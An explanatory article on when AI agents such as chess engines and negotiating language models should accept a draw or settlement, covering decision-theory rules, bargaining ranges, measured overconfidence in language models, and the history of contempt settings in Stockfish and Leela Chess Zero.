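# When AI agents should accept a stalemate, settlement or compromise instead of pressing on

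## How to compare an even outcome with carrying on

Many contests can end without a winner. Chess players agree to a draw, armies sign a truce, and a buyer and a seller settle between their opening prices. An "even outcome" here means any result in which no side wins outright, whether it is an exact tie or a lopsided compromise. An artificial agent, such as a chess engine, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy or a language model haggling on someone's behalf, must repeatedly decide whether to accept the even outcome available now or to press on, which means declining it to try for a better one at the risk of ending up with less.

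Some designers set an explicit number or rule for when an agent should accept an even outcome. Others train the agent on a score, which determines the number without anyone having thought much about it. Nobody chose a number for language models, and researchers try to infer from a model's behavior whether it has one. A little decision theory covers all of these cases, and the details matter because an agent that looks too aggressive or too timid may have any of several quantities wrong, each of which needs a different fix.

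### The basic rule

The *draw value*, d, is how much an even outcome is worth to the agent on a scale where a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1. An agent with d = 0.5 values a certain draw the same as a coin flip between winning and losing. An agent with d = 0.4 would give up a certain draw for a 41% chance of winning and a 59% chance of losing.

Now suppose the agent presses on. It wins with probability w, ends up with a draw anyway with probability q, and otherwise loses. What it can expect on average is its *continuation value*:

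w × 1 + q × d + (1 − w − q) × 0 = w + qd

Settling now yields d. So the agent should press on when w + qd > d. Subtract qd from both sides, divide by 1 − q, and the condition becomes

w / (1 − q) > d

Since 1 − q is the probability that the contest produces a winner, the left side is the agent's share of the decisive results. Later draws don't affect the comparison because they leave the agent in the same position as settling would have.

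If w = 0.3 and q = 0.3, the chance of losing is 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. An agent that values a draw at 0.5 settles, because pressing on is worth only 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. An agent that values a draw at 0.4 presses on, because doing so is worth 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42, even though it knows it is more likely to lose than to win. The two agents are in the same position with the same beliefs, and neither has miscalculated.

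The rule also implies that a tiny chance of winning is no reason to settle unless the chance of losing is at least comparable. Suppose w is only 0.02, the chance of losing is 0.01, and all other outcomes are draws. The agent wins two thirds of the decisive results, so with d = 0.5 it should press on, even though it will almost certainly draw.

All this assumes that carrying on uses no resources and does no harm. Any resources used or harm done must be subtracted from the continuation value. This adjustment hardly matters in chess, but it is most of the calculation in a war.

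### A draw value that comes from the scoring rule

A draw value can reflect either taste or the scoring rules. English league football gave two points for a win and one for a draw until 1981, when it raised a win to three points. On the scale from 0 to 1, the value of a draw fell from 1/2 to 1/3. Attacking had been justified only if a team would win more often than it lost, but now it was justified if the team would win more than once for every two losses. Teams could therefore attack more without becoming bolder, and an observer who took the extra attacking as evidence of boldness would be overlooking the change in points. It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI agent, because a training reward is also a scoring rule.

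Studies disagree on whether the change had its intended effect. Haugen and Heen (2018), in *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives*, report that 27% of matches in the English top division ended in draws between 1946 and 1981, and 27% afterwards. Moschini (2010), in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting*, used data from 35 countries over 30 years and found that the three-point rule reduced the share of draws. For the German Bundesliga, *Does the three-point rule make soccer more exciting?* (2016) reports no evidence that games became more decisive. The inequality above shows that a lower draw value makes pressing on more attractive for fixed w and q. But a new scoring rule also changes the opponent's incentives, and a team that is one goal up now has more to protect, so draws need not become less common once everybody has adjusted.

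The three-point rule also turned football from a *zero-sum* game into a *general-sum* one. Under the old rule every match was worth two points in total, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. Now a decisive match is worth three points in total and a draw only two, so both sides can gain or lose together. Haugen and Heen point out that two equal teams that meet twice in a season get two points each from two draws, but three each if they secretly agree to swap wins. Under the old rule, or under the chess scoring of 1, ½ and 0, the swap would gain them nothing.

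Two players in a zero-sum game who agree about the odds can't both strictly prefer to settle. The earlier agent with w = 0.3 and q = 0.3 would like a draw, but its opponent wins with probability 0.4. With d = 0.5, the opponent's continuation value is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so it should refuse. Both sides can be better off settling only if they disagree about the odds or if carrying on destroys something they could have shared.

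### Offers, limits and the range between them

Bargaining over a price is the standard general-sum case. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which measures how language models bargain, uses a seller who will take no less than $225,000 and a buyer who will pay no more than $235,000. Each figure is that party's *reservation value*, the worst deal it should accept, which is worth the same to it as no deal. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both prefer to no deal, here every price between the two limits. At $228,000, the seller is $3,000 better off than with no deal, and the buyer is $7,000 better off. Any other price in the range splits the same $10,000 differently. If the talks end without agreement, called an *impasse*, neither party gets any of the $10,000.

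If the limits were swapped, so that the seller needed $235,000 and the buyer could pay only $225,000, an impasse would be the right result. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation test for language models, deliberately includes such cases and counts an agreement in them as a failure. Both limits are known to the researchers in that simulation, but outside a simulation they are usually private. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* explains that this makes it hard to know whether a failed negotiation missed a deal that would have benefited both sides.

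A negotiator should accept a price inside the range if it is worth at least the continuation value, and otherwise hold out. (The rule for draws is the special case in which the offer is worth d and the continuation value is w + qd.) Suppose the seller offers $231,000, which is worth $4,000 to the buyer. The buyer thinks that holding out has a 60% chance of bringing the price down to $228,000, worth $7,000, and a 40% chance of ending the talks. The continuation value is 0.6 × $7,000 = $4,200, so the buyer should hold out. If the buyer put the chance of the lower price at 50%, the continuation value would be $3,500 and the buyer should take the offer, so a change of ten percentage points in that estimate is enough to reverse the decision.

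Baarslag and Hindriks, in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, describe the same two risks. An agent that continues may lose the best offer it will ever get, and an agent that accepts may miss a better one. They treat acceptance as a sequential decision, with the opponent's future bids as a random process. As the deadline approaches, fewer bids remain and continuing is worth less, until on the last turn it is worth only what the agent gets if the negotiation fails. A rule-based negotiator in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) roughly follows this logic. Its acceptance threshold falls slowly at first and quickly as turns run out, and on its final turn it takes any offer above its floor.

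In a conflict, the reservation value depends on what each side expects from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two parties can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. In general, if side A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both sides do better than fighting when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the fight.

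Fearon's result requires the parties to be risk-neutral or risk-averse, which for draws means that d is at least 0.5. It also requires a prize that they can divide finely enough and a single true probability of victory. Under these conditions, there is always a deal that both parties prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational parties sometimes miss it mainly because they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or because they cannot make binding promises.

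### Four reasons for refusing

An agent may refuse an even outcome because it puts a low value on draws, is too optimistic about winning, believes this particular opponent is weak, or cares how later opponents will treat it. The four agents below all refuse the draw in the position from the worked example, where the true chances against an equal opponent are w = 0.3 and q = 0.3.

| Reason for refusing | Draw value | Believed w | Believed q | Later benefit | Pressing on | Settling |
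|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low draw value | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Optimism about winning | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Belief that the opponent is weak | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Concern for reputation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A draw can have a low value because of the scoring rule, as in football, or because the decision-maker likes taking risks. Fearon compares a risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler, who accepts a series of bets whose expected result is ruin.

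Optimism shrinks the bargaining range. If both parties in Fearon's example are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and they can't both get $80 out of $100. Even if each is only 70% confident, the fight is worth $50 to both, and the range has shrunk to a single point, an even split. There is good evidence that biases like this keep people from settling. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies of litigants who are mutually optimistic about winning in court and often fail to agree. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which self-serving judgments of what is fair cause impasses, and in which correcting the bias reduces them.

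Language models have shown the same overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models of early 2025 and asked each model privately for its chance of winning. The average should have been 50%, but it was 72.9% before the models heard any opposing argument and about 83% by the final round. In Fearon's example, two parties with 72.9% confidence would each value the fight at $52.90, so no split would satisfy both. A debate is not a negotiation and those models are old, so this is weak evidence of how current systems bargain. But it shows that researchers have measured enough overconfidence to eliminate a generous bargaining range.

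The numbers in the table are deliberately the same for the optimist and for the agent that believes its opponent is weak, because the arithmetic can't separate the two. The difference is that the second agent's belief is about one opponent, so it may well be correct, and it should disappear when the agent faces a stronger one. Chess engines with a "contempt" setting make this distinction harder to see, since they lower the value of draws, usually as a stand-in for assuming that the opponent is weaker.

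Giving way today may damage a negotiator's reputation and bring tougher demands from everyone who hears of it. Refusing can therefore be sensible even when it loses value in the present case, provided that there will be later dealings and that others will learn of the refusal.

### Telling the reasons apart

If an agent follows the basic rule and has no stake in later dealings, a single refusal shows only that w / (1 − q) > d. Many different combinations of beliefs and draw value satisfy that inequality. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this problem with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, each either selfish or fair-minded and holding one of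 three sets of expectations about what responders will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including a purely selfish proposer who thinks the chance of acceptance climbs from zero to certainty as the offer rises to half. Another selfish proposer, who thinks even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, offers a quarter.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities as well as observe their choices. In a game with draws, that would mean asking the agent for w and q before it decides. This helps with language models, but less than one would hope. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) identifies a "belief-action gap", meaning that models do not reliably make the choices their beliefs would justify, whether those beliefs are stated or decoded from their internal activity. A model that reports a 30% chance of winning and then refuses a draw may value draws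 poorly, or it may not be acting on the 30%.

Asking models directly about their values can also mislead. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard economic questionnaires and choice tasks, and found that the estimates did not consistently predict play in three games about shared resources and collective risk. Estimates from play in one game did help somewhat to predict play in the others. Their method fits preferences together with habits such as inconsistency and planning only a few steps ahead, so that reasoning errors are not counted as values.

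The most direct way to find out why an agent refuses a draw is to change one thing at a time. If the agent is told the true odds, an optimist should start accepting, while an agent that places a low value on a draw should keep refusing. If the opponent is replaced with a stronger one, an agent that was counting on a weak opponent should settle. Making the encounter anonymous and final removes reputation as a reason to refuse. Prasad and Nguyen tested the effect of stating the odds in debates between copies of the same model. Average opening confidence was 64.1% when they didn't mention the odds and 50.0% when they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, but in the second case it rose to 57.1% by the end.

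Zhang and colleagues also measured how much better information would improve a model's negotiating. They let the model negotiate normally, then gave it the correct probabilities for its counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance, and finally told it the true values. Knowing the true values closed the entire gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best policy they could compute for the simulator, but only about 2% of the gap for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's problem was how it used the information, so correcting its beliefs would have done little to improve its decisions about when to settle.

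## Stockfish: a penalty on draws, and why it was removed

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in public. From 2012 to 2021 it had a setting, the contempt factor, that determined how bad its position had to be before it would take a draw. The developers changed the setting several times, explained the changes in writing and tested many of them over tens of thousands of games, so the setting's history is unusually easy to follow.

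### The arithmetic of contempt

A chess engine scores each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means the engine's side is about as well off as if it were a pawn ahead in an otherwise level position. To choose a move, the engine searches ahead through possible lines of play, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward, assuming each side picks its best line. Some lines end in a draw under the rules, for instance when the same position occurs three times or when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The engine normally scores those lines as 0, the same as a level position.

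With a contempt of c centipawns, the engine scores a draw as −c. Suppose c = 20 and the engine can force a repetition. If its best alternative scores −10, it plays on, because −10 is better than −20. Without contempt it would repeat, because a draw would score 0. If its best alternative scores −30, it repeats with or without contempt. A contempt of 20 therefore changes the decision only when the best alternative scores between −20 and 0. If c is instead −20, a draw scores +20, so the engine will repeat moves even when it is slightly ahead.

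Raising c lowers d, the value of a draw in the basic rule. However, c is measured in centipawns, which are not probabilities, and a given c does not correspond to a fixed d.

### Games in which people set the number

Contempt is older than Stockfish, and operators used to adjust it by hand for a particular opponent. At the 1990 World Microcomputer Chess Championship in Lyon, the French amateur program Échec was beating the favorite, Mephisto, but it began to repeat moves and the game was drawn on move 32. Mephisto's score was about −2 pawns at the time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *10th WMCCC Lyon 1990*, the tournament director, Mike Valvo, called the result a "draw by reputation", and Échec's programmers had set its contempt factor to four pawns.

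Jean-Christophe Weill, one of those programmers, explains why on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Échec* page. Another of their programs had a bad bug, and they feared that Échec shared the faulty code. They would have been happy with a draw against Mephisto, so they made a draw worth +4 pawns, which is c = −400 in the convention above. Mephisto's programmer, Richard Lang, laughed and set his own program to count a draw as −2. When Échec tried to repeat, Mephisto avoided the draw at first, then accepted it once its own score fell below −2.

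Both programs followed the arithmetic exactly. Échec's programmers had chosen +4 because they expected to lose, and the value stayed the same after the position showed that they were wrong. The final table in the International Computer Games Association's *10th World Microcomputer Chess Championship* has Mephisto first with 6½ points and Échec second with 5½. If Échec had won that game and the other results had stayed the same, both would have finished on 6.

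HIARCS, a commercial engine, had the opposite problem in July 2007. Its operator, Harvey Williamson, explains in the forum thread *2007 World Computer Rapid Chess Championships* (2007) that it had to beat Alaric in its last game to tie for first place. The position was blocked, so he raised contempt to one pawn during the game. Neither side had made a capture or a pawn move since move 99, and the fifty-move rule would have made the game a draw at move 149. HIARCS played a knight move that let Alaric take a pawn, which restarted the count, and Alaric won by checkmate on move 214.

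Williamson admitted that the change had "messed things up", and another participant was sure that the game would otherwise have been a draw. But a draw was worth almost nothing to Williamson, and HIARCS finished second despite the loss. With d close to 0, even a small chance of winning justified playing on under the basic rule. However, a higher contempt setting could make HIARCS avoid a draw but couldn't give it a way to win a blocked position. Changing a setting during a game was also against the rules of computer chess, as an experienced organizer pointed out in the thread, and Williamson conceded that he had been wrong to do it.

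In a more famous case, a program's operators refused a draw without its input. In game five of their February 1996 match, with the score tied, then world champion Garry Kasparov offered IBM's Deep Blue a draw after 23 moves in a roughly level position. The Independent's *Kasparov beats Blues* reports that the operators declined on the advice of their consultant, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue lost the game, and Kasparov won the match 4–2.

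Three weeks later, members of the team confirmed the refusal to Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. "The computer doesn't ever accept draws," said Murray Campbell, who explained that the team could accept one. His colleague Joseph Hoane called the refusal the only human error of the match. Campbell disagreed, and said that everybody would have called them brilliant if they had won. One loss from a level position can't show which of them was right. The team also had a reason to play on apart from the score. Hoane said that grandmasters don't give a computer their best game unless there is money at stake.

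### From a penalty on draws to a bonus for keeping pieces

Marco Costalba added contempt, a penalty on draws, to Stockfish on October 5, 2012. He described the first version as "very crude and very basic" in his note on the code change, or "commit" (Costalba, 2012). The testing site Next Chess Move reproduces the developers' commit notes on pages titled *Dev Builds*. When a line ended in a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule, the program scored it as −c instead of 0, where c was the contempt value. Costalba recommended positive values against weaker opponents and left the default at zero.

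The next day Costalba switched contempt off during analysis, when a person is using the engine to study a position, and made the program calculate the draw score from its own side's point of view. Stockfish's search scores each position for the side to move. If a draw always returns −20, a draw on the opponent's turn counts as bad for the opponent and therefore good for Stockfish, the opposite of what contempt is meant to do. A week later Costalba made the penalty shrink to zero as the game approached the endgame, because it seemed to do harm there.

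This method has a weakness that the fixes didn't address. The penalty applies only when the search reaches an actual draw. If Stockfish trades most of the pieces and reaches an endgame that will almost certainly be drawn many moves later, the position still scores about 0, with no penalty.

Stéphane Nicolet replaced the method in December 2017. Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, called the existing version inadequate and pointed to a recent engine tournament in which the strongest programs, when slightly worse, had stayed in complicated middlegames instead of simplifying into drawn endgames. A contributor called syzygy explains how the new version worked in a forum thread started by Birchfield (2021), *Stockfish no longer has contempt*. At the time, Stockfish evaluated a position by averaging a middlegame score and an endgame score, weighted by how many pieces remained. The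 new contempt left a draw at 0 and added a bonus for Stockfish's side to both scores, twice as large in the middlegame as in the endgame.

Suppose Stockfish is 5 centipawns behind with most of the pieces still on the board, and it can play on, trade into a level endgame or repeat moves.

| Method | Play on | Trade into a level endgame | Repeat moves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contempt | −5 | 0 | 0 | Trade or repeat |
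| A draw counts as −20 | −5 | 0 | −20 | Trade |
| Bonus of 20 in the middlegame, 10 in the endgame | +15 | +10 | 0 | Play on |

If Stockfish can only play on in the middlegame or repeat, the two kinds of contempt lead to the same choice. With the bonus, the earlier positions score +10 and −10 instead of −10 and −30, so Stockfish still plays on in the first and repeats in the second. But the bonus also discourages trades that make a draw likely. The old method lowered the value of a draw, while the bonus raised Stockfish's estimate of its own prospects, on the theory that a stronger player gains more from its strength when more pieces are left.

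Programmers had used a cruder form of the same trick before. When a program had to win, they altered its evaluation so that it overrated its position and played on. The Independent describes a title play-off in which the program Ferret had to win, because a draw would make its rival Shredder the champion. Ferret gained an advantage but failed to make progress, nearly lost, and drew after 101 moves.

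At first, users had to enable the new contempt setting. In January 2018, *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (Nicolet, 2018) set the default to 20 centipawns. The stated purpose was to stop Stockfish from simplifying too quickly when it was very slightly behind, and to keep "the tension a little bit longer".

The setting soon began to vary with the position, unlike Échec's. Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, introduced a base of 18 centipawns plus an adjustment that followed the current score. The adjustment ranged from −20, when Stockfish was more than two pawns behind, to +20, when it was more than two pawns ahead. Total contempt ranged from −2 to 38, so Stockfish applied practically no penalty to a draw when it was clearly losing.

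### Misleading scores for people who weren't playing a match

Most Stockfish users want to know who stood better in a game they have already played. A penalty on draws changes an ordinary position's score only if a draw is part of the best line, while a bonus on every evaluation changes nearly all the scores users see. The default bonus had risen to 24 by the end of 2018, and Birchfield complained that it inflated evaluations by that amount, often on websites that gave users no way to turn it off. She compared it to a coach who overrates the position of whichever side is to move.

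In the Lichess forum thread *Stockfish 10 problem of evaluation*, a player reported a position that Stockfish 9 scored at 0.50 pawns and Stockfish 10 at 0.71. Another user blamed contempt, but the default contempt setting had risen only from 20 to 24 between those versions, which explains little of the 21-centipawn gap.

Some users disagreed with the complaint. One of them argues in *New Stockfish contempt* (2018) that only the moves matter, not the scores, and that Stockfish chose better moves with higher contempt. That is a good answer for someone running a tournament, but it doesn't help a player who wants to know whether White is really ahead, because the displayed score combines an estimate of the position with an adjustment meant to influence play.

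The developers tried to separate the two uses. In April 2018, *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (syzygy1, 2018) added an analysis setting that let users apply contempt to both sides, to White, to Black or to neither. The contributor syzygy later told Birchfield that Lichess could simply have set contempt to 0. She replied with a link to an article on the default effect, people's tendency to leave settings as they find them.

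### Why the developers gave up

In 2020 Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced. This type of network, called NNUE, is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The contempt option still worked with the older, handwritten evaluation but had no effect on the network.

Nicolet (2021) removed the contempt option in June 2021 (*Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*). Nicolet wrote that the developers had "tried quite hard" to make contempt work with the network, "but nothing really worked". They kept the part that followed the current score and renamed it "trend". Tests showed no loss of strength from the removal. In the longer games, the version without the option won 1,601, lost 1,547 and drew 42,020 (93%) against the version with it.

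The reasons the attempts failed are less clear. In Birchfield's thread, syzygy first argued that Stockfish's approach was incompatible with NNUE, because the network produces a single score rather than separate middlegame and endgame scores. Other contributors pointed out that Komodo Dragon, a rival engine with a neural evaluation, still had working contempt. Syzygy then withdrew the objection, since a programmer could add a bonus to the single score and shrink that bonus as pieces left the board. Someone had apparently tried this in Stockfish, but the effect wasn't clear enough. So the developers had practical reasons for dropping contempt, but nobody showed that a neural engine couldn't have it.

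### Which opponents contempt helped against

The developers measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to scoring about 64% of the available points. An early test shows most clearly how contempt helped. In July 2014, *Dev Builds » 20140714-2314* (lucasart, 2014) made 20 the default contempt value, using the old penalty on draws. The default was back at zero by December 2017. Two versions of Stockfish, with and without contempt, each played 40,000 games against Stockfish 3, which was 180 to 190 Elo weaker. The version with contempt did better by 6.4 Elo, with a margin of error of 3.9. It had 1,196 fewer draws, 878 more wins and 318 more losses. In effect, about 73% of the missing draws had become wins, and because a draw is worth half a point, anything above 50% raises the total score.

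The version with contempt also played 40,000 games against the version without it, winning 7,084 and losing 7,073. The difference was 0.10 Elo with a margin of error of 2.0, so the extra risk brought no measurable gain or loss against an equal opponent.

The newer method produced a larger gain of the same kind. Nicolet reported 20,000-game matches against Stockfish 7, in which the existing version led by 121.2 Elo and the new one, with contempt at 40, led by 154.11. This raised the share of points won from about 67% to about 71%. The gain grew steadily with the contempt setting, from nothing at zero to about 30 Elo at 40. These matches can't establish how much contempt would gain against a different engine, because Stockfish 7 was an older version of the same program, roughly 130 Elo weaker than the current one.

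Higher contempt kept winning more points against Stockfish 7, so the developers used games against the current version without contempt to decide where to stop. Nicolet describes tests that continued until the results favored one of two hypotheses, that the new setting was 3 Elo worse or that it was 1 Elo better. Settings of 10, 15 and 20 passed and 25 failed, so 20 became the default. For the later increase to 24, Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, followed the same policy of using the highest contempt that did not weaken Stockfish against a version with none.

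Passing such a test means only that contempt did no detectable harm against an equal, which is much weaker evidence than a gain. Two further tests in Nicolet's note had the same limitation. At a very slow time control, contempt 20 came out 2.28 Elo ahead of contempt 0, with a margin of error of 3.7. It was 0.45 Elo ahead of contempt 7, with a margin of 3.1. Both results are compatible with no difference. The 30 Elo gained against Stockfish 7 is therefore not evidence of how an engine should treat a draw against an opponent of its own strength. In *Stockfish 9's "Contempt 20"*, a chess.com user similarly doubted that the default was ideal against an equal such as Houdini 6.

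Some related ideas did pass a test for improvement against the current version. One was Cardanobile's adjustment to the current score, although a follow-up match measured an advantage of only 1.45 Elo, with a margin of error of 2.9. Five months after the removal of contempt, Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, introduced another, called "optimism". By then Stockfish multiplied the network's score by a factor that fell from 1.8 with many pieces on the board to 0.9 in a pure endgame. A position with a raw score of −10 would count as −18 with the pieces on and −9 after exchanges, so exchanging scored better. If optimism adds 15 before the multiplication, the raw score becomes +5. That counts as +9 with the pieces on and +4.5 without them, so keeping the pieces scores better.

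Nicolet compared optimism to the old contempt but noted that it did not change displayed scores on average, which answered Birchfield's objection. Optimism did not show an improvement in fast games. In slower games, the version with optimism won 30,762 and lost 30,287 against the version of Stockfish it was meant to replace.

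## Leela Chess Zero: contempt as a model of the opponent

Leela Chess Zero, usually shortened to Leela or Lc0, is a free chess engine that volunteers develop, like Stockfish. Its neural network learned chess by playing against itself, the method DeepMind used for AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers found their contempt settings by trial and error, and the numbers meant little outside the program. Leela's version of contempt uses the difference between the players' Elo ratings, which the user enters, to recalculate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

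### Two kinds of even position

Until July 2019, Leela reduced each position to a single expected score that counted a draw as half a win (w + q/2 in the notation of the basic rule). A simplified endgame with a 10% chance of winning, an 80% chance of a draw and a 10% chance of losing has an expected score of 0.5, and so does a complicated middlegame with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. An agent that values a draw at 0.5 can ignore the difference, but an agent with any other draw value needs to know w and q separately. For an agent that values only wins, the endgame is worth 0.1 and the middlegame 0.3.

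Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that networks since then have predicted the probabilities of winning, drawing and losing separately. The post compares two drawn games from one match against Stockfish. In game 53, Stockfish's score was 0.0 from move 22 onward, but Leela kept the probability of a draw under 50% until move 50. Game 71 was a "dead draw" from early on, and Leela's probabilities reflected that. A sample of the program's output gives a 39.5% chance of winning, 32.4% of drawing and 28.1% of losing, alongside a conventional score of +33 centipawns. The basic rule can use these probabilities directly. Leela's share of the decisive results is 0.395 / 0.676, or about 0.58, so it should press on unless a draw is worth more than that.

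The same probabilities can measure how "sharp" a position is, meaning how easily either side could lose it. ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, uses a formula that a Leela developer supplied from the work on contempt. With W and L as the chances of winning and losing, it is

sharpness = (2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)])²

The endgame above has a sharpness of about 0.2 and the middlegame about 1.4. ChessEngineLab applied the formula to two positions that Stockfish evaluated at about −0.5 pawns. One came from a 2021 game in which White was a piece and three pawns down but Black had serious trouble developing, and its sharpness was 1.8. The other position had a sharpness of 0.14.

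### From a rating difference to new probabilities

Version 0.30.0, released in 2023, introduced the new contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes the settings, which amount to four steps:

1. The user enters the draw rate that the network predicts from the starting position, about 58% for the strong networks of the time. This is the reference point.
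2. The user enters a playing strength. Weaker players make more mistakes and draw less often, so the program lowers the chance of a draw to suit them.
3. The user enters contempt as a rating difference, and the program shifts probability from losses to wins for the stronger side.
4. The user chooses whose side the difference applies to. In a match, Leela detects which side it is playing. In analysis, the user has to specify White or Black.

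A simple model shows how this works. Members of a programmers' forum set it out in a thread started by Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, which traces it to an older program for calculating ratings. Let b be one side's advantage and e the tendency of the position to end in a draw, both in rating points. Then

f(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

W = f(b − e), L = f(−b − e), D = 1 − W − L

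Running the model backward recovers both quantities from the probabilities:

b = 200 × log₁₀[W(1 − L) / (L(1 − W))]

e = 200 × log₁₀[(1 − W)(1 − L) / (WL)]

Ajedrecista showed that the sharpness formula equals (400 / (e × ln 10))², so it contains the same information as e. In this model, calibrating to weaker players lowers e, and contempt is added to b. Leela uses its own constants to convert ratings, so the figures below illustrate the method and are not the program's exact output.

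The example uses a balanced position with the reference draw rate. It assumes that players of the chosen strength would draw this position only 40% of the time, and that one side has a contempt of 100. The last two rows repeat this for the simplified endgame.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame, from the network | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.50 |
| Middlegame, calibrated to the players | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.50 |
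| Middlegame, with contempt of 100 | 43.2% | 37.3% | 19.4% | 0.62 |
| Endgame, calibrated to the players | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Endgame, with contempt of 100 | 16.5% | 77.6% | 5.9% | 0.55 |

A draw is still worth 0.5. If Leela can repeat moves for an immediate draw, trade into the endgame or keep the middlegame, these choices are now worth 0.50, 0.55 and 0.62. It plays on, as Stockfish did when it had a bonus for keeping pieces, but nobody had to set a bonus for each stage of the game. Leela prefers complications because it models the opponent as weaker. With contempt at zero, all three choices are worth 0.5 again.

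Leela also avoids the inflated scores that annoyed Stockfish's users, because a separate setting controls which score it displays. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the default is 1, which makes the program try to show an objective score while contempt still influences its moves. At 0, it shows the probabilities adjusted for contempt.

Contempt has less influence on which moves the program searches first, because those come from the network's move suggestions, which the rescaling doesn't change. The developers therefore advise letting the program search at least 10,000 positions before relying on the result.

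### When a draw is as bad as a loss

A separate setting, DrawScore, introduced in March 2020, changes the value of a draw. At 0, scoring is normal. At −1, a draw is as bad as a loss for White, as in an "Armageddon" tie-break, where Black wins the match if the game is drawn. Leela scores a loss as −1 and a win as +1, so in ordinary chess scoring these settings make a draw worth 0.5 and 0 points to White, respectively.

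The two settings can lead to different moves. Suppose White can choose between the calibrated middlegame, with a 30% chance of winning, 40% of drawing and 30% of losing, and a gamble with a 35% chance of winning, 5% of drawing and 60% of losing. With DrawScore at −1, White should take the gamble because it offers the better chance of winning. With normal scoring and a contempt of 100, White should decline it because its expected score is 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the middlegame. DrawScore makes risk worthwhile against any opponent, while contempt does so only to the extent that a weaker opponent is likely to mishandle the position.

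DrawScore disappointed its developers. It had little effect on Leela's choice of openings, and a network they trained entirely on Armageddon games suffered because White's chances of winning games between strong engines were too slim. HIARCS had the same trouble in its blocked position. For a must-win game, the developers now suggest combining DrawScore at −1 with contempt based on the players' real ratings, but they say this makes little sense for engines or for top grandmasters in slow games.

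### Starting a piece down

Contempt is hardest to use in odds games, which Leela starts without one of its pieces. Each exchange brings the opponent closer to a winning endgame, and Leela would lose against perfect play. An ordinary engine has trouble in these games because nearly all its moves look losing.

Contempt can make such a position look playable. Suppose the network gives Leela a 2% chance of winning, 28% of drawing and 70% of losing. In the model above, b is about −412. A contempt of 412 raises b to zero, and the probabilities become 18% for a win, 64% for a draw and 18% for a loss. The program can then distinguish moves that preserve practical chances from moves that don't.

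The project put a bot called LeelaKnightOdds on the chess site Lichess in 2023. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, the bot's search treated the human as a 2800-rated player and itself as 3300, a contempt of 500. By December the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the bots, had doubled the contempt (Kaufman 2023, *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*). The earlier release post had suggested 250 for the same handicap. Contempt is now measured in rating points, but people still choose the value partly by trial and error.

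The results have been remarkable:

| Handicap | Opponent | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

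The Nakamura scores come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela gave up its queen. The next two rows are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the last is from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

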